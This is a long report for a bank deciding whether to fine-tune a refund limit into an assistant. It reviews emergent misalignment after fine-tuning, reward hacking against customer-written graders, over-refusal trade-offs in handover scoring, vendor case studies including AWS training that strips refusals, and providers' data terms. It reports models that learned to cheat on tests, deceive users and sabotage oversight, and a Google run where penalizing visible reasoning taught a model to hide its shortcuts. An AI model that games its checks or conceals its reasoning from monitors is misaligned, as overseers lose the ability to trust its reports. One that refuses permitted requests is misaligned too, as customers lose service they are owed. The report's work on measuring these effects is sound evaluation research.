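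A little more training also undid most of the damage. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers, and training it on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviors didn't fully return to their original level.

### How common it is with ordinary business data

Researchers in 2026 tested training data closer to what a company might use and found widely varying rates of misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on MASK, an honesty test, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A bank's records could contain some risky advice but are unlikely to consist entirely of it.

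Even a model trained on harmless data can score as slightly misaligned. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes a model trained on examples of aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers to eight open questions, 54 (5.88%) met the usual definition of misaligned. Models that other researchers had trained on deliberately bad code scored a similar 4.01%. Either harmless data can cause misalignment, or the AI judge counts odd answers as malicious, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. A bank that finds 5% misaligned answers in its variant therefore can't conclude from that rate that its training data was bad, and would have to read the answers.

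Wang and colleagues also trained models on natural data written by people, which probably resembles a bank's transcripts more than any synthetic set does. This caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that rewriting the prompts of three datasets in other formats, while keeping the content the same, greatly changed the amount of misalignment. Earlier studies had found stronger effects from datasets in which a user asks for advice than from code, and a bank's support conversations look more like the advice datasets.

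A buyer could check its data before paying for a training job. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a procedure in which an AI model examines a dataset and predicts whether it will cause emergent misalignment. A classifier then removes the rows it classifies as likely to contribute.

Good behavior may spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded beneficial behavior in realistic situations and reported that this broadly improved alignment. A buyer that rewards honesty toward customers might get some of this benefit, but rewarding a model only for keeping to a dollar limit gives it much less to generalize from.

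### Reward hacking with a customer's grader

In customer-defined training, the customer writes the grader and is often the only one to check it. Even a grader written by OpenAI can reward the wrong thing, as happened when the o4-mini variant learned to pad its medical answers with synonyms. Researchers still disagree about whether a model that learns such a trick also becomes worse in other ways.

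The strongest evidence that training on one task can change a model's other behavior comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, which thezvi discusses in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat on tests and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and misaligned behavior rose on all the evaluations. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. Passing chat tests is therefore weak evidence that a bank's assistant will behave well when it calls payment tools.

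Anthropic found three remedies that worked:

- preventing the cheating
- making the safety training more varied
- telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting

With inoculation, the model still learned to cheat but no longer became misaligned in other ways. Splitting a refund into two payments of $175 is itself the violation, so inoculation is of limited use to the bank, which still has to close the loophole in the grader.

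Other results are milder. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to reward hack frequently through reinforcement learning alone but did not become broadly misaligned, and the reward hacking carried over only to tasks similar to those in training. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test but deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. The hints in Anthropic's study may explain part of the difference. A bank with a grader the model can exploit should probably expect the milder outcome, but more deception would still be a serious fault in an assistant that has to tell staff which refunds need approval.

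### A penalty that taught concealment

In October 2026, Google described a case in which penalizing a model for cheating went wrong. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer. The case appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

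During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% figure reflects the true increase. Someone reading the reasoning could then have spotted 89 of the first 100 shortcuts but only 80 of the final 126, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have grown from 11 to 46. A company that counted only the mentioned ones would have seen a 10% drop while the total rose by 26%.

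In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't available for scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The penalty may not have caused the increase in shortcuts, which the ordinary pressure to score well could explain.

Letting a grader read a model's reasoning doesn't always have a measurable effect. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the reasoning (CoT, or chain of thought) of some recent models during training. It found no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals misbehavior, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The faulty grading had affected only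 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the affected models had learned to leave out worrying material. Seeing the reasoning also had no easily measured effect on these graders' scores, whereas Google's scoring penalized what the reasoning revealed. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading reasoning because it expects that enough of this pressure would do damage.

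A penalty discourages whatever the grader can detect. Suppose the bank uses an AI judge that looks for the words "refund" and "over $200" in the assistant's replies. The assistant could avoid the penalty by keeping to the limit or by calling the payment a goodwill credit. A program that adds up the money leaving the account would count the payment whatever the assistant called it, so the bank should base its penalty on the payment record.

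When the assistant pays too much, the bank should also make sure that admitting it doesn't lower the score. The bank needs at least one check that doesn't affect the score, such as staff reviewing a random sample of conversations, because training puts no pressure on the model to get past that check. A fall in violations on the training grader is little evidence of improvement unless the independent count falls too.

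OpenAI's self-serve graders received the answer and the tool calls but not the reasoning, so a customer couldn't have repeated Google's mistake directly. A bank that writes its own training procedure for an open-weight model could, so it would have to make sure that its grader doesn't see the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it stays informative, because, according to Redwood Research, researchers have observed that training on a model's outputs alone can also change its reasoning.

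### Permitted requests after a restriction

A reward for keeping a rule can also make a model refuse requests the rule allows. Training on example answers had a similar effect in Fazlija and colleagues' study, where models turned away more supervisors who were entitled to the information. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the scores determine how doubtful a model must be before it refuses.

The bank's multiplied formula gave a handover half the points of a completed refund. Replacing that half with an adjustable value h gives:

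**score = rule kept × (h + (1 − h) × task done)**

Handing a request to staff always scores h. Paying it in full scores 1 if the payment is allowed and 0 if it isn't. If, judging from the conversation, the payment has a probability q of being forbidden, paying scores 1 − q on average. A handover therefore scores better whenever

**q > 1 − h**

| Score for a handover (h) | The model does best to hand over when the chance of a violation exceeds |
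|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 5% |

The choice of h matters mostly in unclear cases, such as when a customer disputes two charges that may count as one, or mentions an approval that the conversation doesn't confirm. For a plain request for $120 or $350, h has little effect because q is close to 0 or 1. A bank that raises h to be safe trains the model to refuse on weaker suspicion.

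That may be the right choice. If an improper refund costs the bank $300 and a needless handover costs $15 in staff time, handing over is cheaper when q is above about 5% (15 ÷ 315). But with h at 0.95, a model that sends every customer to staff loses only 0.05 points on each permitted request.

Small error rates also add up, because most requests are permitted. If 5% of 100,000 conversations involve more than $200, the bank wants 5,000 handovers. A variant that needlessly hands over 5% of the rest adds another 4,750 and nearly doubles the work for staff.

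*C-ΔΘ* found that training only on refusals makes needless refusals worse, so the training file should include permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a $50 refund for someone who mentions a supervisor. The final test should use different requests of the same kind. Refusal examples added to protect the model's general safeguards also push it toward refusing, so the bank should measure needless handovers again after adding them.

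### From research models to commercial services

Several of these findings come from commercial models. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o. Screening the training data may not prevent these effects. Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect data that looks innocent may pass a check for malicious content.

The size of the effect in a current service is harder to judge. A variant as damaged as the GPT-3.5 Turbo of 2023 would probably fail OpenAI's current tests. A customer is more likely to get a smaller loss that stays within the thresholds, or a change that none of the 13 categories covers, such as a model that deceives staff more often. The experiments with stronger effects also used more training than a cautious buyer might. A bank that trains on 300 conversations is far from training on 6,000 examples of bad advice, but research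 on sets of 100 harmless examples shows that a small file does not guarantee safety.

The results for penalties and reward hacking transfer less directly to customers' training. Google's run was small, Anthropic's model had received hints about cheating, and both companies trained on their own tasks. Customers' jobs are usually shorter, so concealment should have less time to develop. But a bank writing its first grader is more likely to leave a loophole than a developer that has written thousands.

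The bank can measure most of these effects by running the same tests on the base model and the variant. The tests should include harmful requests (especially about fraud), questions that invite a lie, and requests for permitted refunds, and some should let the model use its payment tools. They should also cover general ability, since Thomson Reuters found that even light fine-tuning made a model lose other abilities.

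The research applies most directly to buyers of open-weight models, because they may be training the same models the researchers used. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice, and Microsoft has added it to its fine-tuning service.

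## Case reports: what buyers have had trained into their models

Most companies that have trained their own model variants wanted a model that knew their field better or did a task more accurately. In 25 published cases, no buyer's main aim was to make a model do less. One company, Intercom, trained a model to decide when a customer should talk to a person, which is half of the bank's rule. Two providers built variants that refuse less than the original models.

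| Main aim | Number of cases | Companies and products |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 7 | Harvey's case-law model, Thomson Reuters, Reddit, C3 AI, Cisco, ByteDance, Nomura Research Institute |
| Accuracy | 13 | SK Telecom, OpenAI's eight reinforcement fine-tuning cases, Cursor, Nimbus Therapeutics, Sony, Bridgewater |
| Cost | 2 | Indeed, Appian |
| Fewer refusals | 2 | Amazon's adjustable content settings, Anthropic's Claude Gov |
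| Restriction | 1, in part | Intercom |

Some cases fit more than one row. Reddit, for instance, wanted to run fewer models and catch more rule-breaking posts. The table groups cases by the aim that the company or its provider stressed most.

### Knowledge, accuracy and cost

The oldest detailed cases come from OpenAI's Custom Model program. SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, spent several weeks with OpenAI fine-tuning GPT-4 for customer service conversations in Korean. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, first tried OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and a system that looked up relevant documents. In OpenAI's *Harvey*, co-founder Winston Weinberg says that looking up documents works only for very simple legal questions. Harvey and OpenAI therefore trained a model on court decisions, first from Delaware, then from the whole United States. Lawyers at 10 large firms compared its answers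 with GPT-4's.

OpenAI's best-known reinforcement fine-tuning customers are Accordance AI, which does tax analysis, and Ambience Healthcare, which assigns ICD-10 diagnosis codes. VentureBeat repeated OpenAI's figures for both. Reddit's figures come from a talk by one of its engineers, Rosa Català, at an AWS conference. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

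| Company | What it trained | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | GPT-4, for telecom customer service | Summaries 35% better, recognition of customers' intent 33% better, satisfaction 4.5 out of 5 against 3.6 | OpenAI |
| Harvey | A custom OpenAI model, on case law | 83% more factual responses than GPT-4; lawyers preferred its answers 97% of the time | OpenAI and Harvey |
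| Indeed | GPT-3.5 Turbo, to explain job recommendations | Prompts 80% shorter; messages up from under 1 million to about 20 million a month | OpenAI |
| Accordance AI | An OpenAI reasoning model, on tax analysis | Accuracy up 39% | OpenAI |
| Ambience Healthcare | An OpenAI reasoning model, on medical codes | 12 points above a physician baseline | OpenAI |
| Reddit | Amazon's Nova, on content moderation | Precision up 26 points, recall up 16 points; in a second project, 25% fewer missed threats | Reddit |

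These figures are hard to compare. A 39% improvement in accuracy could mean a rise from 50% to 69.5% or from 30% to 41.7%. The 97% preference for Harvey's model also reflects several qualities, because Weinberg said lawyers usually chose its answers for being longer and more complete.

OpenAI lists eight reinforcement fine-tuning cases, including chip design, scheduling and legal document review. Techzine says SafetyKit trained a model for content moderation. SafetyKit's and Reddit's projects involve rules, but the models apply those rules to other people's posts. Reddit's precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, and its recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged.

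Other buyers trained models on knowledge that public data lacks. C3 AI, a business software company, has a proprietary system for writing applications. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that models that could only look up the system's documentation passed 11% of C3's internal coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools passed about 60% but took roughly two minutes to respond. C3 now trains its own model, Narwhal, and has trained five generations of it as better open-weight models appeared. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested several open-weight models, chose Kimi K2.5 and trained it in coding environments like those in its product. Cisco did similar work for cybersecurity, and ByteDance for online shopping.

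The AWS speakers also cited four customers of Nova Forge, Amazon's service for training from early checkpoints. Nimbus Therapeutics merged several specialized drug-discovery models into one. Nomura Research Institute trained a model for Japanese finance, and Sony used reinforcement learning for a legal research assistant. Appian, which has its own language for automating business processes, expected a tuned Nova to beat Claude Sonnet 4 while costing less and running faster. AWS gave only general claims of better performance for these four.

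### A custom model inside a product that uses many models

The best-documented effort is Thomson, a model that Thomson Reuters released in August 2026. The company owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* how a team of no more than three dozen engineers and scientists retrained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B in three months. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole effort cost about $40 million in salaries and computing over two years, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026).

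Across the team's benchmarks, Thomson averaged 78.5%, against 73.0% for the original Qwen and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. Legal and general experts also rated more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system had produced them, and preferred Thomson's system to each of five from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomson's system had licensed legal and news databases, while its rivals had the open web, so the experts' preference reflects the data as much as the training.

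Thomson Reuters uses the model in its legal product, CoCounsel, to review large sets of documents. Lorica reports that the model handles only about 5% to 10% of the computing that produces CoCounsel's answers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handle much of the rest. Cursor and C3 also offer their own models alongside other companies'.

For a cautious buyer, this arrangement limits what a trained-in rule can achieve. If the bank trained its refund limit into a variant that handled 10% of its conversations, the other 90% would run on models without that training. The bank would still need the prompt or the gateway for those, and the gateway could cover the variant too.

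### The closest cases to a trained restriction

A useful precedent for the bank would be a buyer that trained a model to decline requests, stay within its job or ask a person first. There is none among OpenAI's eight reinforcement cases, the customers AWS presented for Nova Forge or the companies Lorica describes. A web search for trained handoff or escalation found only Intercom, though a single search could easily have missed others.

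Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' support questions. The company first used a prompted language model to decide whether to pass a customer to staff, for what reason, and which guidelines applied, and added fixed rules, such as not offering a person twice in a row. The company says this setup worked well, but the model was slow and Intercom had too little control over decision thresholds. It tried fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and eventually built a custom model that performs several related tasks. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, reports that the new model's escalation decisions are more than 98% accurate, and that it cut delay and resolved more conversations.

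A model with 98% accuracy may still miss many handovers. Suppose 5% of 100,000 conversations need a person, as in the bank's case. The model would make 2,000 mistakes. If all were missed handovers, 40% of the 5,000 customers who needed a person would not reach one, whereas if all were needless handovers, all 5,000 would. The bank would need to know the rates of both missed and needless handovers, and it would probably accept more needless ones to avoid missed ones.

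Intercom's model also makes a narrower decision than the bank's assistant. It judges whether a conversation should go to staff, and Intercom trained it for speed and accuracy, whereas the bank wants an assistant that refrains from actions it could take. Intercom's design still has an advantage for a cautious buyer, because a separate model scores each conversation and the company can change the threshold at any time without retraining.

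Intercom's customers can't train this model on their own rules, so they write them as guidance that applies while the agent runs. Fin recommends guidance for subjects such as billing and legal advice, for vulnerable customers, and for people who ask the same question twice. Intercom trained the model to recognize when a person should step in, and left each customer's particular rules, such as a $200 limit, in text the customer can edit.

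Decagon, another seller of customer support agents, also fine-tunes small models for specific functions. Decagon's *Fine-tuning AI agents* gives speed and reliability as the reasons.

### A rule about looking things up first

Thomson Reuters trained its model to follow one procedure that resembles a workplace rule. Its research agent can search the company's databases, but every model the team tested sometimes answered a question from memory without searching. Those answers looked well researched, but a typical one contained seven invented links.

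To correct this, Chen and colleagues recorded research sessions, picked out the points where the agent needed to search next, and had several models continue from each point. A simple program then paired a continuation that called at least one search tool, as the better example, with one that answered without using any tool, as the worse. Preference training on these pairs made the model more inclined to search before it wrote.

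The bank could copy this method by stopping a conversation just after a customer claims that a supervisor approved a $900 refund. In the worse example, the model would pay the refund at once, and in the better one, it would look up the approval. Because both examples continue the same conversation, the training signal concerns that decision and not differences in how the conversations began.

Thomson Reuters did this to make its answers more accurate. A lapse there does limited harm because a lawyer can check a citation before using it, whereas a lapse at the bank pays out money. On long legal research tasks, the finished model scored 88.9%, compared with 87.3% for the original Qwen. On tax research, it scored 82.4%, compared with 78.7%. Those gains reflect all of Thomson's training, so they don't show how often the model still skips a search.

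### An owner's values in the weights

Thomson Reuters also changed how the model handles contested political, historical and social topics. It wanted answers that followed the Public AI Constitution, an openly drafted set of principles, instead of the values that came with Qwen. A team that included researchers at Imperial College London made the change in two steps.

The first step edited the weights without ordinary training. The researchers gave the model one set of prompts on sensitive topics and another on neutral ones, and recorded its internal activity just before each answer. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction, v, that separates the two kinds of prompt. The standard form of the edit changes a weight matrix W as follows:

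**W′ = W − λ × v × (vᵀW)**

The term vᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that lies along v, and λ is the fraction of that part to remove. If λ is 0.8, a fifth remains. The researchers improved this method by placing the correction where it would least disturb the model's other predictions.

The second step was preference training. Experts corrected some of the model's answers, and three other AI models rewrote more of them to fit the constitution. Each training pair used the corrected answer as the better example and the original as the worse one. An AI judge discarded any rewrite that refused, deflected or was vague. The training therefore taught the model to give a balanced answer where it might have avoided one, which is closer to loosening a model than to restricting it.

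The model's score rose by about 75 points out of 100 on a test of geopolitical topics graded by five AI judges. Its general ability changed by no more than a point, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. The results on broader benchmarks are less reassuring. The table compares the original Qwen, the intermediate model after these two steps (called Snowdon) and the finished Thomson.

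| Test | Original Qwen | Snowdon, after the change of values | Finished Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| Robustness | 66.7% | 42.2% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% |

Snowdon gained almost 34 points on neutrality but lost about 24 on robustness and 17 on adversarial testing. A buyer who looked only at the 0.8-point drop in refusals would have missed those losses. The refusal result may differ from the other two partly because the refusal test ran with the model's reasoning switched off. Later training, which included safety examples meant to restore weakened abilities, recovered most of the losses, but Thomson still scored below the original Qwen on robustness and adversarial testing.

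This is the closest published case to an owner choosing a model's values. The training, done by a large team with a research partner, succeeded on the intended measure, but its side effects took further training to repair. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the model always follows the constitution.

### Amazon's adjustable content settings

Training that loosens a model's restrictions is sold commercially. A developer's safeguards can block legitimate work, such as a security team's request for a sample phishing email to train its staff. According to AWS's *Teaching models to forget*, rewording the prompt can't overcome these refusals because the tendency to refuse is in the model's weights.

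In October 2025, AWS introduced Customizable Content Moderation Settings for its Nova models. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) restricts them to approved business uses. They cover four areas:

- safety, including dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
- sensitive content, including profanity, nudity and bullying
- fairness, including bias and cultural considerations
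- security, including malware and malicious content

Customers can't change the controls that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy. At launch the settings applied to two models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, in one US region.

AWS, not the customer, trains a LoRA adapter and shares it with the approved customer, who copies it into its own account to get a private variant of the model. AWS also relaxes the filter that checks the model's output, but only for the policies it has approved for that customer.

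To train the adapter, AWS collects requests in the chosen area and creates two answers to each. One is a refusal, which the model should forget, and the other is the target, a useful answer. The method is a form of DPO, whose standard loss is:

**loss = −log σ(β × [h(target) − h(refusal)])**

**h(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)**

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model under training gives answer y to request x, and p₀ is the same probability in the original model. So h measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls when the target becomes more likely and the refusal less likely.

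AWS calls this reverse DPO because Nova's original safety training pushed in the opposite direction. An older method, negative preference optimization, penalizes the refusal without training the model toward a target, and in AWS's tests it barely moved Nova away from its refusals. With reverse DPO, the model ranked the target above the refusal in nearly all training pairs after about 30 steps.

AWS tested the result on Nova 2 Lite.

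| Requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |
| Red-team prompts | 98.1% | 47.0% |

The training reduced the model's abilities only slightly. Its score for following instructions fell from 94.1% to 92.6%, and its math and coding scores each fell by less than two points.

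This is good evidence that preference training can change what a model will do in chosen areas. A bank could use ordinary DPO to make a model refuse more. But Amazon was working with its own model and its own specialists, and the model still refused 24% to 46% of the requests in the four areas. A restriction that failed that often would be useless for payments.

AWS states that the variant behaves identically to the original Nova in areas the customer hasn't changed, but its reported results cover only the targeted areas and general ability, so they don't test that claim. AWS also reports a drop on red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke a model into bad behavior. It doesn't break the figure down by policy area, so it is unclear whether the additional answers all fell within areas that a customer could have approved. Other researchers have found that narrow training can weaken unrelated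 safeguards, so a buyer should test both the areas it changed and those it didn't.

AWS also gives different advice in *Responsible use*, its guide to the first generation of Nova, which recommends improving the prompt when Nova blocks something. The two pieces of advice are compatible if rewording helps when a model misreads a harmless request but not when the request falls into a blocked category.

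Nova Forge offers similar freedom. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, AWS gave two examples of adapting the safety settings so that the model does more. A security firm may need to simulate cyberattacks, and a media company may need to generate characters that it owns but that a general model refuses to draw.

### Claude Gov

Governments have also received looser variants. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work with classified material. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages critical to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better.

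It makes sense for a general model to treat a document marked secret with caution, since most people who paste one into a chat window shouldn't have it, but intelligence agency staff handle such documents as part of their ordinary work. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who said the company had custom-built the models for these customers.

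Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. In its announcement, Anthropic gives no refusal rates and doesn't explain how it reduced refusals, so outsiders can't compare the change with Amazon's. The case still shows that a developer will build a separate variant for one group of customers when it considers their needs legitimate and important enough.

### Adding a limit and removing one

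Buyers who want fewer refusals have a stronger reason to seek a trained variant than buyers who want more limits. A buyer can add limits around any model with a prompt, a gateway or a human approval step, but none of these reliably gets a useful answer from a model trained to refuse. Case reports are therefore more likely to describe training that reduces refusals, even if training in a restriction works equally well.

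A bank can restrict its assistant without its provider's consent, but a buyer who wants a closed model to do more usually needs it. AWS advises public bodies to check the provider's terms before working on a model, because some restrictions are absolute while others allow exceptions. Buyers of open-weight models have more freedom. AWS lets customers run DPO on more than 20 of them, and DPO can strengthen or weaken a refusal.

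Frequent rule changes are another reason to keep rules out of the weights. Reddit protects its users with adapters that detect spam, harassment and violent content. Català said that when a new threat appears, the company has to collect data, train a new adapter and deploy it, which can take days to weeks while users remain exposed. She also said that giving every community its own model would require more than 100,000 models. Reddit plans to train one model that understands its communities well enough to cope with new threats. A bank with different refund limits for each country or type of account would face a smaller version of the same problem.

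Buyers' stated reasons for training are consistent with this. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, a July 2026 newsletter, gives three common ones: fixing one fault through the prompt creates another, costs grow with use, and providers change or retire models or raise their prices. The first could apply to restrictions, for example if a bank's refund instruction stops working each time someone edits another part of the prompt, but the newsletter presents it as a general performance problem.

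### How much the missing cases mean

The absence of a clear restriction case is only weak evidence that buyers don't train restrictions. If Intercom's model doesn't count as a restriction, none of the 25 published cases was one. The formula for a clean test gives the highest share of restriction projects that this result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%**

So even if these cases were a random sample, as many as one project in nine could have had restriction as its main aim. But OpenAI and AWS chose customers whose results would help sell a service, and higher accuracy is a better selling point than a list of things an assistant declined to do. Failed projects also tend to stay private. Thomson Reuters, for example, told Lorica about the damage from its early light fine-tuning after its later model had succeeded.

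A buyer with a sensitive rule has its own reasons not to publicize it. If the bank announced that it had trained its assistant to resist false claims of a supervisor's approval, fraudsters would learn which claim to refine. A hospital or an insurer might not want to reveal that its assistant had once given advice it shouldn't have. Some restriction projects may also be part of published projects on other subjects, as Thomson Reuters' rule about searching first is part of a project about legal knowledge.

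Case reports are more useful for learning what companies did than how well it worked. They give concrete details about costs, staffing and choice of base model, and Intercom's decision to keep customers' rules in editable text is evidence of what a specialist vendor found practical. Most of the performance figures come from sellers or owners who chose their own tests and had no outside check. Chen and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they ran the original and retrained models on the same tests and published the losses as well as the gains.

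A bank that wants a precedent can ask a provider to introduce it, under a confidentiality agreement, to a customer that trained a restriction into a model. The bank should ask that customer how often the model broke the rule before and after training, on requests that weren't in the training data, and how often training made it refuse requests that the rule allows.

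## Contracts and data terms: whether customers' training material reaches the shared model

The bank's refund limit could reach the shared model only if the provider reused the files the bank uploaded or the conversations its variant produced. The large AI providers promise business customers not to train shared models on such material by default. OpenAI has a setting that lets customers permit this training, and it has rewarded customers for turning it on.

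### The default promises

OpenAI's standard business contract, which dates from May 2025 judging by its version number, lets OpenAI use a customer's inputs and outputs only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may not use them to improve its services "unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use". Product-specific terms override this contract in a conflict, but OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, mention fine-tuning files only in connection with copyright and similar claims, so the restriction still applies. A contract that OpenAI offers to US government buyers is more explicit, and bars training any models on their content except in fine-tuning solely for the customer's benefit.

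OpenAI publishes a table for technical staff, current as of autumn 2026, that shows whether it trains on data from each of its services. According to the table, it doesn't train on data from fine-tuning jobs or evaluations. The bank submits its grader as part of the fine-tuning job, so the same should apply to the grader. OpenAI keeps both kinds of data until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store ordinary prompts and answers.

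OpenAI separately promises not to share a customer's fine-tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models. *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes this promise from OpenAI's privacy page as updated in May 2026.

Anthropic makes the most direct promise. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Its *Service Specific Terms*, which are undated, define fine-tuning files as customer content, so the ban covers those files.

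On a page whose last logged change was on October 3, 2025, Microsoft promises not to train foundation models on customers' prompts, outputs or training data without their permission or instruction. It also does not give OpenAI any of this data, so if the bank trains an OpenAI model through Microsoft, OpenAI never receives the refund files. For models from other developers in its catalog, Microsoft promises not to use fine-tuning data to improve anyone's model except as the customer directs.

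Google's standard business terms contained a similar default in July 2026. According to *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a 2024 copy of the terms with a Japanese translation, Google owns the intellectual property in a fine-tuned Google model, but only the customer may use the model, even after the contract ends.

AWS states that a customer's data and custom models stay in the customer's own account. According to AWS's undated *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, software screens the requests that a deployed Nova Forge model receives, AWS staff don't read them, and the service doesn't store them. These commitments concern where the data is kept and who sees it, so the bank should also look for an explicit ban on training on its data in the terms of the particular AWS service it buys.

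| Provider | Date of the terms | Training shared models on the customer's material | Use of the variant | How a customer can consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2025 to November 2026 | Not by default | Customer only | Account settings |
| Anthropic | June 2025; one document undated | Not by default | No separate rule | Development Partner Program |
| Google | July 2026 for the default, 2024 for variants | Not by default | Customer only, though Google owns the rights | Permission |
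| Microsoft | October 2025 | Not by default | Customer only | Permission or instruction |
| Amazon | Undated | Data stays in the customer's account | Stays in the customer's account | No sharing program in these documents |

The contracts restrict the bank as well. OpenAI's customers may not use its models' answers to develop competing AI models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. A bank that wants to train an open-weight model on transcripts from its old OpenAI assistant should therefore ask whether OpenAI would regard the result as a competing model. OpenAI does allow customers to train models that mainly classify data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models. A private guard model that labels proposed refunds as allowed or forbidden would probably fit that exception.

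### Gaps in the defaults

New customization services often start as previews, when data promises are weakest. Google Cloud applies no data-processing terms to previews unless it states otherwise, and tells customers not to put personal data into them. Microsoft warns that its previews, which included Frontier Tuning when it was announced, may follow different privacy practices. These terms don't show that either company trains on preview data, but the bank should get the no-training promise in writing before it uploads anything.

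Feedback is another way a customer's material can reach the shared model. OpenAI may use a customer's feedback about its services without restriction, and Anthropic may use it too. If the bank tells OpenAI that the model pays a $900 refund whenever a customer mentions a supervisor, OpenAI can use that complaint to change the shared model without any change to the bank's settings. A clear complaint may be the simplest option for a buyer who wants the tendency fixed for everyone. The contracts don't make clear whether a transcript attached to the complaint counts as feedback or as protected content, so the bank should attach an invented transcript.

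Employees can also expose company material to training by accident. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. If a manager drafts the refund policy in such an account without opting out, OpenAI has more freedom to use that draft than the thousands of training requests the bank uploads through its business account.

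Developers may also keep customers' data for safety review even when they promise not to train on it. Anthropic can designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then retain and review customers' inputs and outputs, even if it had promised a customer zero retention. This also applies to Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, where Anthropic otherwise has no access to customers' data. OpenAI reserves a similar right for some models. Safety review isn't training, and Anthropic's ban on training contains no exception for it, but it leaves the developer holding material it otherwise wouldn't have.

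### The default before March 2023

OpenAI used to have the opposite default for business data. In 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained partly on prompts from customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

OpenAI took these prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and left out those from customers' live products. It had told Playground users that it might train on what they typed. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. All of the roughly 31,000 training prompts in the final stage, reinforcement learning, came from customers.

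Customers' prompts therefore influenced which situations the model practiced, while the contractors decided what counted as a good answer. If the bank had typed its refund rule into the Playground in 2021, the shared model might have practiced following such a rule, but the bank would have had no say in the scoring. A grader, unlike a prompt, contains the buyer's own judgment of answers, so it is more useful to a developer and reveals more about the buyer.

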